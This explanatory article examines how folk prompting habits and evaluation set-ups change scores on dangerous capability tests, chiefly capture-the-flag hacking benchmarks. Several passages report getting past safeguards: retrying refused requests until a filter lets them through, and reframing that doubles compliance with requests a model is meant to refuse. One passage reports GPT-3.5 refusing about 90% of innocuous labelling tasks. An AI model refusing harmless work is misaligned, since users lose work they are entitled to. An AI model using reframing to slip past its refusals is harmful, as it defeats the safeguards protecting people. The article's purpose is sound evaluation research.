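# Folk Prompting and the Measurement of Dangerous AI Capabilities

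## What is folk prompting, and where does it enter a dangerous capability test?

Folk prompting is advice about how to word a request to an AI model that people pass on by anecdote, without a tested reason why it should work. Examples include offering the model a tip, telling it that it is an expert, and asking it to take a deep breath. Most of this advice circulates among people who want better essays or code. It matters for safety because people who test models for dangerous abilities also have to write prompts, and they draw on the same advice.

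A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as finding exploitable software flaws or helping to make a pathogen. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes such tests for hacking, persuasion and deception, and "self-proliferation", an agent's ability to acquire resources and improve itself. Developers compare the results with thresholds they set in advance, which Google DeepMind calls Critical Capability Levels. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of them, but its ability to help with cyberattacks had risen enough that the company began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. If clumsy prompting had lowered the model's score, the company might have taken those steps later or not at all.

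### One hacking task from start to finish

Evaluators often test hacking with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must find a hidden string, the flag, by decoding a file or breaking into a system. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such challenges from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site. Google DeepMind used it in its 2024 dangerous capability tests, where Gemini Ultra 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks. Newer models solve most of the tasks. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 89.7% on a public version of the test, according to its documentation, Inspect Evals' *InterCode*. The test is still a useful example because anyone can read the code and see what the developers chose.

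The Inspect Evals developers first chose which tasks to count. They dropped 22 challenges that need internet access, which left 78. DeepMind had dropped a different set, and its paper gives the number as 19 in the main text and 26 in the appendix.

The text of one surviving task permits the model to read a Python script, "unpackme.flag.py", that contains the hidden flag. Before this text, the model receives a system prompt, the standing instructions for the whole run. Inspect's *Tutorial*, the guide to the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a short version that opens with "You are a Capture the Flag player", describes the format of the flag and asks the model to explore and submit. The role is the first choice made by habit, since the tutorial doesn't compare this prompt with one that leaves the role out. The second is in the full version, which also asks the model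 to reason step by step about each action. The third, which is easy to overlook, is a default prompt that the software adds unless the tester switches it off, so the model receives a role even if the tester doesn't write one. Inspect's *ReAct Agent* reproduces this default prompt, which begins "You are a helpful assistant attempting to submit the best possible answer".

The scaffold now takes over. This program turns the model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop of actions. The model writes a little reasoning and a command, perhaps one that prints the contents of the script. The scaffold runs the command inside a sealed container and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes the next command, and so on until it calls a "submit" tool with its answer. It can use a command line (Bash), Python and several dozen packages that the developers installed in advance,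 guessing what the tasks would need.

When a model stops without calling a tool, the scaffold sends a nudge that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In April 2026 Inspect Evals switched to a newer scaffold whose nudge also includes a reminder to submit. The developers noted in the changelog that the extra sentence "may bias models toward earlier submission", a kind of hunch that people in this field rarely write down so plainly.

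Every run needs a stopping rule. The full version ends a run after 50 messages or three wrong submissions, while the tutorial's version of the same test stops at 30 messages. The original benchmark allowed ten turns, which *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) found was too few, because agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. Other testers set a token budget, which limits how many tokens, or word pieces, the model may process. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise of government institutes that set the budget at 2.5 million tokens per run. Some prompts also tell the model its budget. One in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test on simulated company networks, reads: "You have a 500-round budget. Use as much of it as possible."

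The last step is scoring. Inspect's scorer passes a run if the flag appears in the submitted answer. *Cybench* (2024), a harder set of 40 professional-level challenges, also passes a run if the flag appears in the output of a command. An agent that prints the flag on its last turn but never submits it would therefore fail under Inspect's rule and pass under Cybench's. Testers must also decide how to count repeated runs. For a separate set of in-house challenges, DeepMind ran each one ten times and recorded a success if at least one run worked, according to Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*.

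The set-up is all of these choices together, which covers everything about a test run except the model and the task. Published set-ups for InterCode-CTF alone differ in nearly all of these choices.

| Set-up for InterCode-CTF | Tasks counted | Limit on one run | How tries count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals | 78 | 50 messages | One run, up to three submissions |
| Turtayev and colleagues, starting point | 85 | 10 actions | One run, or any success in ten |
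| Turtayev and colleagues, best agent | 85 | 30 turns | Any success in five runs |
| Seah and colleagues, baseline | 79 | 2.5 million tokens | Average over ten runs |

### Four kinds of lore

The habits in such a set-up fall roughly into four kinds. Magic phrases are short wordings that people expect to raise performance on any task, and the most common is the request to reason "step by step". A persona is a role that the prompt gives the model. For example, another sample test in the Inspect tutorial, on security advice, starts with "You are a computer security expert".

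Formatting habits concern how the prompt and the answer are laid out. Practitioners often ask for answers in JSON or XML, which other programs can read easily. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) compared several such formats on models from 2023, along with small changes such as adding a space at the end of the prompt. They found that even the space changed some answers.

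Scaffolding tricks are the fourth kind. The Cybench agent has to fill in five fields at every turn: Reflection, Plan and Status, Thought, Log, and Command. Only Command does anything in the container; the other four are meant to make the model take stock first. *BountyBench* (2025), which tests agents on real software flaws, uses the same design for its own agents. Such techniques usually spread this way, from one codebase to the next. They aren't necessarily bad. Some scaffold is necessary, because an agent without tools can't open a file, but it's less clear that the refinements help. According to Inspect's documentation, it is "surprisingly difficult" to hand-tune an agent that beats the plain loop across varied tasks.

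### Where the best-known tips came from

"Let's think step by step" began as a measured result. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) placed the sentence at the start of the model's answer, let the model write out its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The team compared 16 wordings. "First," alone reached 77.3%, "Let's think like a detective step by step" 70.3%, and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, slightly worse than no phrase. The successful phrases differed in wording, but all led the model to write out intermediate steps. On two sets of commonsense questions, "Let's think step by step" brought no clear gain.

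A language model generated the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) set up a loop between two models. The first received earlier instructions, sorted by score, with some sample problems, and generated up to eight new instructions at a time. The second, Google's PaLM 2-L, attempted grade-school mathematics problems with each new instruction, and the scores were added to the list. The "deep breath" instruction scored highest, with 80.2% on the test problems, compared with 71.8% for the phrase of Kojima and colleagues and 34.0% for no instruction.

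The mention of breathing may not be what helps, because a search that used a different model to propose prompts ended at "Break this down.", which scored 79.9% without it. An older, wordier version of the step-by-step request scored only 58.8%. Nobody could have predicted this order from the meaning of the prompts, and all the scores come from a single 2023 model.

The advice to offer a tip started as a joke. On 1 December 2023 a programmer who posts as Thebes reported on social media that a flippant post about tipping ChatGPT had led someone to ask whether a tip would help, and that a test showed it did. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*, Thebes compared a prompt that ruled out a tip with prompts that promised $20 or $200 for a perfect solution. The test measured only the average length of five responses to each prompt. Five responses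 are very few, and a longer answer may not be more thorough. The post still spread widely enough that Salinas and Morstatter included tips of $1 to $1,000 in the experiments they ran that same month.

The best-known endorsement of threats came from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, in an All-In podcast episode dated 20 May 2025 (*Sergey Brin, Google Co-Founder*, 2025). According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", and specified physical violence. MediaPost's *Google's Brin Claims AI Works Better When Threatened* adds the example of threatening to kidnap the model. Brin's remark carried weight because he has better access to such models than almost anyone, but it was still an anecdote. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, tested tips and threats in a controlled trial that summer and found no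 meaningful overall effect.

Two of these four tips rest on careful experiments. They become folk prompting when someone applies them to another model and another kind of task without testing them again. Kojima and colleagues tested their phrase on reasoning puzzles with the models of 2022, and a phrase derived from it is now used in a hacking test for models released years later.

### Elicitation, and what a failure leaves open

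Elicitation is evaluators' formal term for trying to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task. It includes improving prompts, adding tools or a scaffold, and keeping the best of several tries. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the work as "part science, part craft" and adds that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. The institute has written a checklist to make its own practice more uniform, though it treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms. According to AISI, research suggests that good elicitation can improve performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times the computing power.

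The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test recorded and the score a better set-up would have produced from the same model. In 2024, Turtayev and colleagues gave GPT-4o the standard ten-step agent, and it solved 26 of 85 InterCode tasks. With ten tries at each task and nothing else changed, it solved 43. With a step for written reasoning before each action, a planning step, more tools, 30 turns and five tries, it solved 79. The gap was therefore at least 53 tasks, and it may be larger because nobody knows whether the last agent was the best possible one. The same is true of any estimate of the gap.

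Refusals can hide ability as well. A model that declines to write an exploit scores the same zero as a model that can't write one. Developers can avoid this by testing a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Outside testers often have to use the public version. Inspect has a setting that lets them repeat a refused request, since some requests are close enough to a filter's boundary to pass on a second try. In the scaffold that Inspect Evals retired in April 2026, a model that was repeatedly stopped by a content filter could loop until the run had used up its messages.

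A success shows that the capability is there, but a failure may be due to the model or the set-up, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Until May 2026, one of the DeepMind challenges in the Inspect Evals collection asked for the administrator's "password hash", a scrambled form of the password, although the correct answer was the password in plain text, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would have failed. Seah and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of their baseline InterCode runs. It found the agent trying to open a missing, corrupted or wrongly formatted file in about half of the runs, and it flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks.

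Successes also need checking, because a model may have seen the answer in its training data. The agents tested by Turtayev and colleagues occasionally guessed flags that belonged to other tasks, which suggests that they had memorised some material. A flag that an agent demonstrably worked out for itself is stronger evidence about its capability than a failed run, because a different prompt might have turned the failure into a success.

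A successful test sets a lower bound, a level the model certainly reaches. Safety decisions often need an upper bound, a level the model is claimed not to exceed. An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, depends on an upper bound. Failed tests supply one only with the further claim that no better set-up would have succeeded. Even specialists use the terms loosely. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a security model, points out that OpenAI reports hacking scores based on twelve tries per task, without the budget and scaffold details needed to reconstruct them, and calls such figures "legitimate upper bounds for risk governance". These scores are more generous than single-try scores, but they still show only what the model managed in those tries, and a thirteenth try or a different scaffold might have got further.

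## Do magic phrases and expert personas raise scores?

Magic phrases and expert personas mostly don't raise scores. Several research groups have tested popular prompting advice by giving a model the same questions many times and changing only the phrase. Politeness, offers of tips, threats, emotional appeals and expert roles usually change average accuracy on a whole test by a few points at most, in either direction, though the same phrase can change the success rate on a single question by 60 points.

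Nearly all of these trials use multiple-choice exams instead of hacking or biology tasks, so they provide only indirect evidence about dangerous capability evaluations. Their advantage is that a researcher can easily ask the same exam question a hundred times.

### The Wharton trials

The most systematic attempt is a series of four reports from the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. The first, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tested the effect of politeness on two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both models answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, which are PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists get about 65% of them right. Some prompts opened with "Please answer the following question" and others with "I order you to answer the following question". The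 team ran every question 100 times with each prompt.

They then counted the questions that a model got right in all 100 tries, in at least 90, and in at least 51. For GPT-4o, none of these counts differed reliably between the two openings. GPT-4o-mini did about six points better with "Please", but only on the most lenient count.

The differences on individual questions were much larger. "Please" raised GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question compared with "I order", and lowered it by 63 on another. The ten largest swings in each direction were all at least 22 points. These twenty swings mostly cancel, so together they shift the average over all 198 questions by less than half a point.

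Chance can't explain swings of this size. If a model solves a question half the time, its scores on two batches of 100 tries will rarely differ by more than 14 points. The wording changed how GPT-4o handled those questions, but nobody knows in what way, and the researchers could not predict which questions' scores would rise or fall.

The scoring rule affected the results far more than the politeness of the prompt did. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o passed about 47% of the questions when a majority of tries had to be right, and about 30% when all 100 did, which is only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing on a single try. Removing a sentence that specified the answer format also lowered the score under the strictest rule by 9 to 12 percentage points.

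The second report tested the request to think step by step. According to Wharton's *Research and Insights*, which summarises the series, models that don't reason by default improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, gained only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer. Kojima and colleagues had measured a far larger gain in 2022, probably because older models didn't already work step by step without being asked.

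In the third report, Meincke and colleagues tested tips and threats and found no meaningful overall effect. They tried eight additions to a plain prompt on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, the reasoning model o4-mini, and two of Google's Gemini Flash models. The additions included tips of a thousand and a trillion dollars, the plea "This is very important to my career!", and threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and a set of 100 engineering questions with ten options each, and the team asked each one 25 times per prompt.

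Eight additions and five models make 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each test. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about two of them statistically significant. The team found five significant differences on GPQA, all in the Gemini models, and ten on the engineering questions. So a few of these effects are probably real, but they don't establish a reliable technique. A fake email threatening the model with shutdown lowered scores because the Gemini models responded to the email instead of the question. The one notable gain, close to 10 points, was for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions, with a story in which the model needs money for its mother's cancer treatment. No other model had a similar gain.

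Scores on single questions again changed widely, rising by up to 36 points and falling by up to 35. These changes are weaker evidence than those in the first report, because each question was tried only 25 times with each prompt. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each of 198 questions correctly, and a researcher compared two batches of 25 tries per question using the same prompt, the largest gap would be close to 40 points by luck alone. Not every question has even odds, but some of the apparent sensitivity to threats is surely noise.

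The fourth report tested expert personas. According to Wharton's summary, a role such as "You are a world-class physics expert" did not reliably improve accuracy on hard academic tests. An expert persona from the wrong field sometimes did worse than no persona. Telling the model that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler often lowered its score. Personas can therefore have an effect, but it is easier to make a model act less capable than more capable.

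### Does rudeness help?

The Wharton team found that politeness makes no difference on average. A few months later, a small study, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), seemed to show that rudeness improves accuracy. The researchers had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, and put them to GPT-4o in five tones. The politest prompts included "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the rudest "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% to 84.8%. The researchers ran the questions ten times in each tone and found statistically significant differences between eight of the ten possible pairs of tones.

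A four-point difference on a 50-question test is two questions. The statistics make it look more impressive because they treat the ten runs, rather than the 50 questions, as the sample. GPT-4o gives nearly the same answers every time, so scores barely vary between runs. All ten very polite runs scored between 80% and 82%. This is good evidence that the result would recur with the same 50 questions, but a general claim about rudeness needs evidence that it would recur with different ones. In the simplest case, only two questions flipped, both in favour of rudeness, and two chance flips would go in the same direction half the time.

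In December 2025, Cai, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 exam questions in six subjects, using a very polite and a very rude opening from the earlier study, plus a neutral version. This time the researchers compared the tones question by question, which is the right way to compare them.

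The very rude prompt now scored slightly lower than the politer ones. In 36 comparisons with a politer prompt, it scored lower in 27, higher in five and the same in four. Most of the gaps were tiny. Of all 54 comparisons in the study, four were statistically significant, and chance would produce two or three. The largest gap was 3.2 points, for Llama 4 Scout in philosophy. When the team pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, every gap shrank below two points, and only three of 18 were significant.

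Kumar and Dobariya then returned to the question in a larger study, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (July 2026). They tested seven tones, from flattery to threats, on four models with 570 questions. The best tone for one model was the worst for others.

| Model | Most accurate tone | Least accurate tone | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rude (89.04%) | Neutral (87.84%) | 1.2 |
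| GPT-5-nano | Very rude (86.98%) | Polite (86.18%) | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Neutral (90.12%) | Rude (87.65%) | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Neutral (88.25%) | Rude (85.26%) | 3.0 |

The prompts also differed in their instructions. The rude one read, in part, "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", which is both an insult and an instruction to be brief, while the polite one asked the model to evaluate the question carefully. Three of the four models wrote their shortest answers after the rude prompt, but the experiment doesn't show whether they responded to the hostility or followed the instruction.

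Answer length varied much more than accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote an average of 1,222 tokens per question after the neutral prompt and 2,195 after the polite one. On an exam, the extra tokens only increase the bill. In an agent test with a fixed token budget, a polite phrase that makes the model wordier could leave it with fewer turns and so lower its hacking score.

Emotional appeals follow the same pattern. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on six benchmarks, adding a sentence that expressed happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger before each question. Most of the changes in score were close to zero. On grade-school mathematics, a DeepSeek model scored 95.0% with no emotion and between 94.6% and 95.4% with each of the six. Stronger wording ("extremely afraid" instead of "afraid") had little additional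 effect, and sentences written by graduate students had about the same effect as sentences from GPT-4o. Paraphrasing the mathematics problem lowered scores more, to as low as 88.4% for the DeepSeek model. Scores varied more on questions about social situations, where mood might plausibly matter, but no emotion helped consistently there either.

One result in this study suggests that question-level effects are partly predictable rather than pure noise. The team trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, using thousands of earlier questions labeled with the emotions that had led to a correct answer. On five benchmarks, its choices matched or beat the average result of a fixed emotion. The gains were modest, though, and they depend on a large set of solved questions of the same kind, which a dangerous capability evaluation with 40 or 80 tasks does not have.

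### Expert personas

Personas deserve a closer look than tips or threats because evaluators use them. Advice to use them is about as old as the chatbots. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit post from June 2023 that recommended the formula "Act as a" followed by a role. It also reviews 21 papers that used personas to improve a model's performance. Fifteen of these tested only OpenAI's models, and some did not include a run without a persona for comparison.

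Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran the first large trial that same year, in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tested 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as mother or friend, on 2,410 factual exam questions, and later extended the work to open-weight models from 2024. No role raised scores over the plain question by a statistically significant margin, and some lowered them. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than roles that didn't, and telling the model whom it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer") worked slightly better than telling it who it was.

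Zheng and colleagues then picked, with hindsight, the persona that had done best on each question. Accuracy rose significantly, but with 162 attempts at a four-option question, some role will often land on the correct answer by luck. Testing whether the right persona helps therefore requires choosing it beforehand. The team tried several ways to do this, including a classifier they trained for the purpose, but the predictions were often no better than picking a role at random.

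Luz de Araujo and colleagues found somewhat more favorable results. They tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Their first requirement was that an expert persona should not lower scores, and personas met it on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and persona. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B with a persona that another model had tailored to each question, such as an expert in ancient history. Its scores rose on 37% of the tasks and fell on none. In the worst case, a very narrow expert role lowered Gemma-2-27B's scores on 22% of the tasks and raised them on half as many.

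Irrelevant details had an effect these researchers did not expect. They told the models that their name was Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favourite colour was green, and the worst of several such prompts lowered performance by almost 30 points. That figure doesn't show what a typical name does, but every task had at least 200 questions, far too many for luck to produce a drop of this size. The team tried to make models ignore such details and succeeded only with the largest ones.

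For a hacking test, this suggests that a line like "You are a Capture the Flag player" is probably harmless and might help a little, but that some caution is warranted about the decorative biographies people give their agents. Neither conclusion is firm, because answering exam questions is very different from working at a command line for an hour.

The most recent trial tested both personas and politeness on a different kind of system, a decision model. Such a model chooses among fixed options, such as the departments that could handle a support ticket, by estimating how likely each one is to fit a given text. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, November 2026), an independent study, tested each of five personas and five polite openings on Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, with three wordings of the instruction and 600 new items from each of four datasets. Personas changed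 accuracy by -0.3 points on average and politeness by -0.1, and the results ruled out an average effect of more than two points in either direction. A line in capitals telling the model to think carefully had no measurable effect.

Bodner could show the same two-point limit for only four of the seven other decision models. Politeness lowered one OpenAI model's score by 1.4 points. The personas and polite openings scored about one point higher than a neutral opening of the same length, a difference that just missed statistical significance, so a small benefit is still possible.

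The study is useful because Bodner measured other changes to the prompt on the same scale. Adding correctly labelled examples similar to the item raised Jev's accuracy by 7.7 points. Where the options had invented names that explained nothing, a one-line description of each added 25 points. Bodner also cites earlier work in which rewording a rule for ranking tickets changed Jev's score by 24 points. These changes give the model information about the task, which a persona or a "please" does not. If this pattern carries over to agents, evaluators would do better to check whether the task description is complete than to try out new roles.

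### The law school test

Most of the models in these trials date from 2024 or are small, cheap versions of larger ones. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on the admission test for American law schools. The LSAT has multiple-choice questions in logical reasoning and reading comprehension and requires no legal knowledge.

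Ku compared three prompts. The minimal one named the type of question and asked for the answer. The second combined two kinds of folk prompting. It told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score of 180, and it told the model to identify premises and conclusions, eliminate each wrong answer with a reason, and confirm its choice. The third asked for only the letter of the correct answer. Every model answered 1,037 questions from ten past tests under each prompt.

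| Model | Minimal prompt | Expert persona and procedure | Letter only | Comparisons shown to be equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 8 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 5 of 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 4 of 9 |
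| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 0 of 9 |

No model's overall score differed significantly between the prompts. A test that is too small would also find no significant difference, so Ku added an equivalence test. It assumes that two prompts differ by at least two points and counts them as equivalent only if the data rule this out in both directions. Ku compared three pairs of prompts on the whole test and on each of its two parts, which made nine comparisons per model. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the prompts were equivalent in all nine. The only significant difference on either part was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse at logical reasoning with the persona.

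However, a score near 98% leaves little room for improvement. With the minimal prompt, GPT-5 missed about 12 of the 1,037 questions, so a perfect prompt could have added no more than 1.2 points. Half of the equivalence result, that the expert prompt doesn't raise GPT-5's score by two points, was therefore certain before the experiment began. The other half is informative, because a bad prompt could have lowered the score substantially, but none of the three prompts lowered it.

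The models with room to improve are the two small ones at the bottom of the table, which were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Ku found no significant effect of the prompt for them either, but none of their results passed the equivalence tests. Their answers vary so much from run to run that even 1,037 questions are too few to rule out a two-point difference. Ku concludes that prompt design is "not a lever" for reasoning models on the LSAT. That conclusion is fair for this test, but the results are much weaker evidence about hard evaluations on which a strong model solves half of the tasks, which is where a few points might matter.

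GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, two of the strongest models, did score lower when the user switched off the reasoning that comes before the answer. GPT-5 fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4 from 97.9% to 95.4%. These drops are larger than the effect of any prompt on any of the top five models, and they show that the test could still detect differences this close to the ceiling. The built-in reasoning may also explain why the elaborate prompt did not help. The models reasoned first even when the prompt asked for a single letter, so instructions on how to reason told them to do something they were already doing.

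Ku also ran the three prompts on a newer test of 77 questions, which its administrators released after all the models had finished training. One of the small models scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt, 59.7% with the expert persona and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, a statistically significant difference. Someone who had run only this test could have concluded that telling a model to answer with a single letter raises its score by 17 points. On the older test's 1,037 questions, the letter-only prompt led to a score half a point lower than the minimal prompt did.

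### How a useless phrase wins a contest

Chance alone can produce such a result. Suppose a tester tries ten ineffective phrases on 50 questions, and the model has an independent 50% chance of solving each question on every attempt. The score for any one phrase then has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7.1 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The tester should therefore expect the best phrase to score about 61%, 11 points above the true average of 50%.

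With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation falls to 1.6 points and the winner's expected lead to about 2.4. With Cybench's 40 challenges, the expected lead would be 12 points. The lead is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so a tester needs four times as many questions to halve it.

The tester in this example hasn't cheated. The phrase did come first, and anyone who repeats the contest with the same saved answers will get the same winner. The mistake shows up only on new questions, where the phrase's expected score is 50% again. Folk prompting rarely includes that test. People try out phrases, share the ones that seemed to work and forget the others, and eventually nobody knows how many phrases were tried.

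Real models are less erratic than the one in the example. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five repeat runs on 93% of the LSAT questions. When most answers stay fixed, the scores for different phrases rise and fall together, so luck produces smaller leads. But people on the internet try far more than ten phrases, which makes a large lead by luck more likely.

Bodner measured how easily this happens. Under a loose screening rule used early in the study, which set no minimum effect size, 12 of 53 edits that added no content to the prompt passed as improvements. Bodner then set stricter rules, fixed them before each round and tested the survivors on items that the models had not yet seen in the study. Of the first 25 results that passed, 15 held up in a later recheck with more demanding statistics.

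In dangerous capability evaluations, the tester wants the best performance the model can give, so trying many prompts is part of the job. If an agent solves a hacking challenge with the tenth phrase tried, that success counts towards the lower bound on what the model can do. But the tester can't conclude that the phrase helped, or expect the winning prompt to score as well on the next set of challenges. To support either claim, the tester would have to run the winning prompt again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

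### Ability and willingness

In tests of dangerous abilities, a phrase can change whether a model attempts the task as well as whether it finds the right answer. Models seldom refuse to answer chemistry exam questions, but they often refuse requests to exploit a software flaw, and those refusals count as failures.

A prompt can raise or lower a model's score without changing its ability. In late 2023, Salinas and Morstatter used a version of GPT-3.5 to label ordinary texts, and some of their prompts were ones that people had circulated as a way to loosen the model's restrictions. With two of these, the model instead declined to answer about 90% of the time, although the questions were innocuous, and its measured accuracy dropped from almost 79% to between 4% and 6%. The refusals lowered the score even though the model could still do tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive.

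A more common worry is that a change of framing makes a model more compliant. Wharton researchers found that reframing a request could more than double the rate at which GPT-4o-mini complied with requests it is meant to refuse, from 33.3% to 72.0%. If those requests had been items in a capability test, the score could have doubled without any change in the model's knowledge.

A made-up case shows how this would mislead an evaluator. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks in a hacking test when it tries, but refuses half of them regardless of difficulty, so it scores 30%. The evaluator then adds a persona that makes the request look like legitimate security work. Refusals fall to 10%, and the score rises to 54%. The model can still solve the same 60% of tasks when it tries, but the evaluator would see the 24-point rise as added hacking skill, and a guide to prompting might well recommend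 the persona on those grounds.

With a helpful-only model, the evaluator would see about 60% with and without the persona, and would know that the persona had affected only willingness. If the score still rose, that would be some evidence that the persona improves the work itself. Outside testers who have only the public model can count refusals separately and report the success rate among the tasks the model attempted. This method is rougher because a model may refuse the hardest or most dangerous tasks more often, and it may also make low-effort attempts that wouldn't be counted as refusals.

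## How much do formatting and technical faults change a score?

In one 2023 experiment, meaningless formatting changes, such as a different separator between two labels, moved a model's score by almost 88 points. The effect often shrinks to a few points when the scoring program recognises correct answers in any form. Technical faults, such as a broken tool or a reply cut off halfway, can also make a capable model fail, however good the prompt.

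Formatting can affect a score by changing the model's performance or by changing whether the scoring program recognizes its answer. Suppose a tester relabels the options of a multiple-choice question from letters to numbers. The tester will see a zero if the model switches from the correct option to a wrong one, but also if it still picks the correct option and replies "The answer is (2)" when the scoring program accepts only a bare "2".

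### Colons and capital letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built prompts from a small grammar of formats that an ordinary user might choose. They varied the separators, spaces, capital letters and numbering of options, but kept the worked examples the same. They ran 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks on LLaMA-2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5.

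For each task, the study drew ten formats at random and recorded the spread between the best and worst scores. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the headline figure was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. A wider search through 320 formats found spreads of up to 87.6 points for a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B and 56.2 for GPT-3.5.

Some of the spread between formats is luck. If ten equally good formats each gave a model an independent 50% chance on each of 1,000 questions, the best would beat the worst by about five points on average. A spread of 7.5 points is therefore modest, but a spread of 76 points is too large to be explained by luck.

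In one task, the model had to sort short passages by the kind of stereotype they contained. When the team scored it by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the valid answers, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. When the reply had to begin with the right answer, removing the colons lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%. This stricter rule also widened the typical spread, to between 12 and 28 points depending on the model, partly because the models often gave no valid answer.

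A format that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. When one format beat a second on one model, it also did so on another model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) reports a similar reversal on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-3.5 scored higher with JSON prompts (59.7%) than with Markdown (50.0%), while a GPT-4 model scored higher with Markdown (81.2%) than with JSON (73.9%).

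### How much is due to rigid scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. Where possible, they scored the replies both with conventional rules and with a language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

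On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 model under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between different prompts' rankings of the four open-weight models also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

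A judge could score consistently while repeating the same mistake, so human annotators checked 600 answers from each benchmark. Their verdicts closely matched the judge's. On mathematics problems, a rule-based program that recognises equivalent expressions produced rankings about as stable as the judge's.

The comparison has a weakness on multiple-choice questions. The conventional method compares the probabilities of the options, while the judge scores a written reply, so part of the improvement may come from having the model write its answer out. Answers to individual questions also still changed with the prompt. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2 was right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12 on only 52% of the sampled questions. Similarly, in the Wharton trials of politeness, results changed a lot on individual questions but hardly at all on average.

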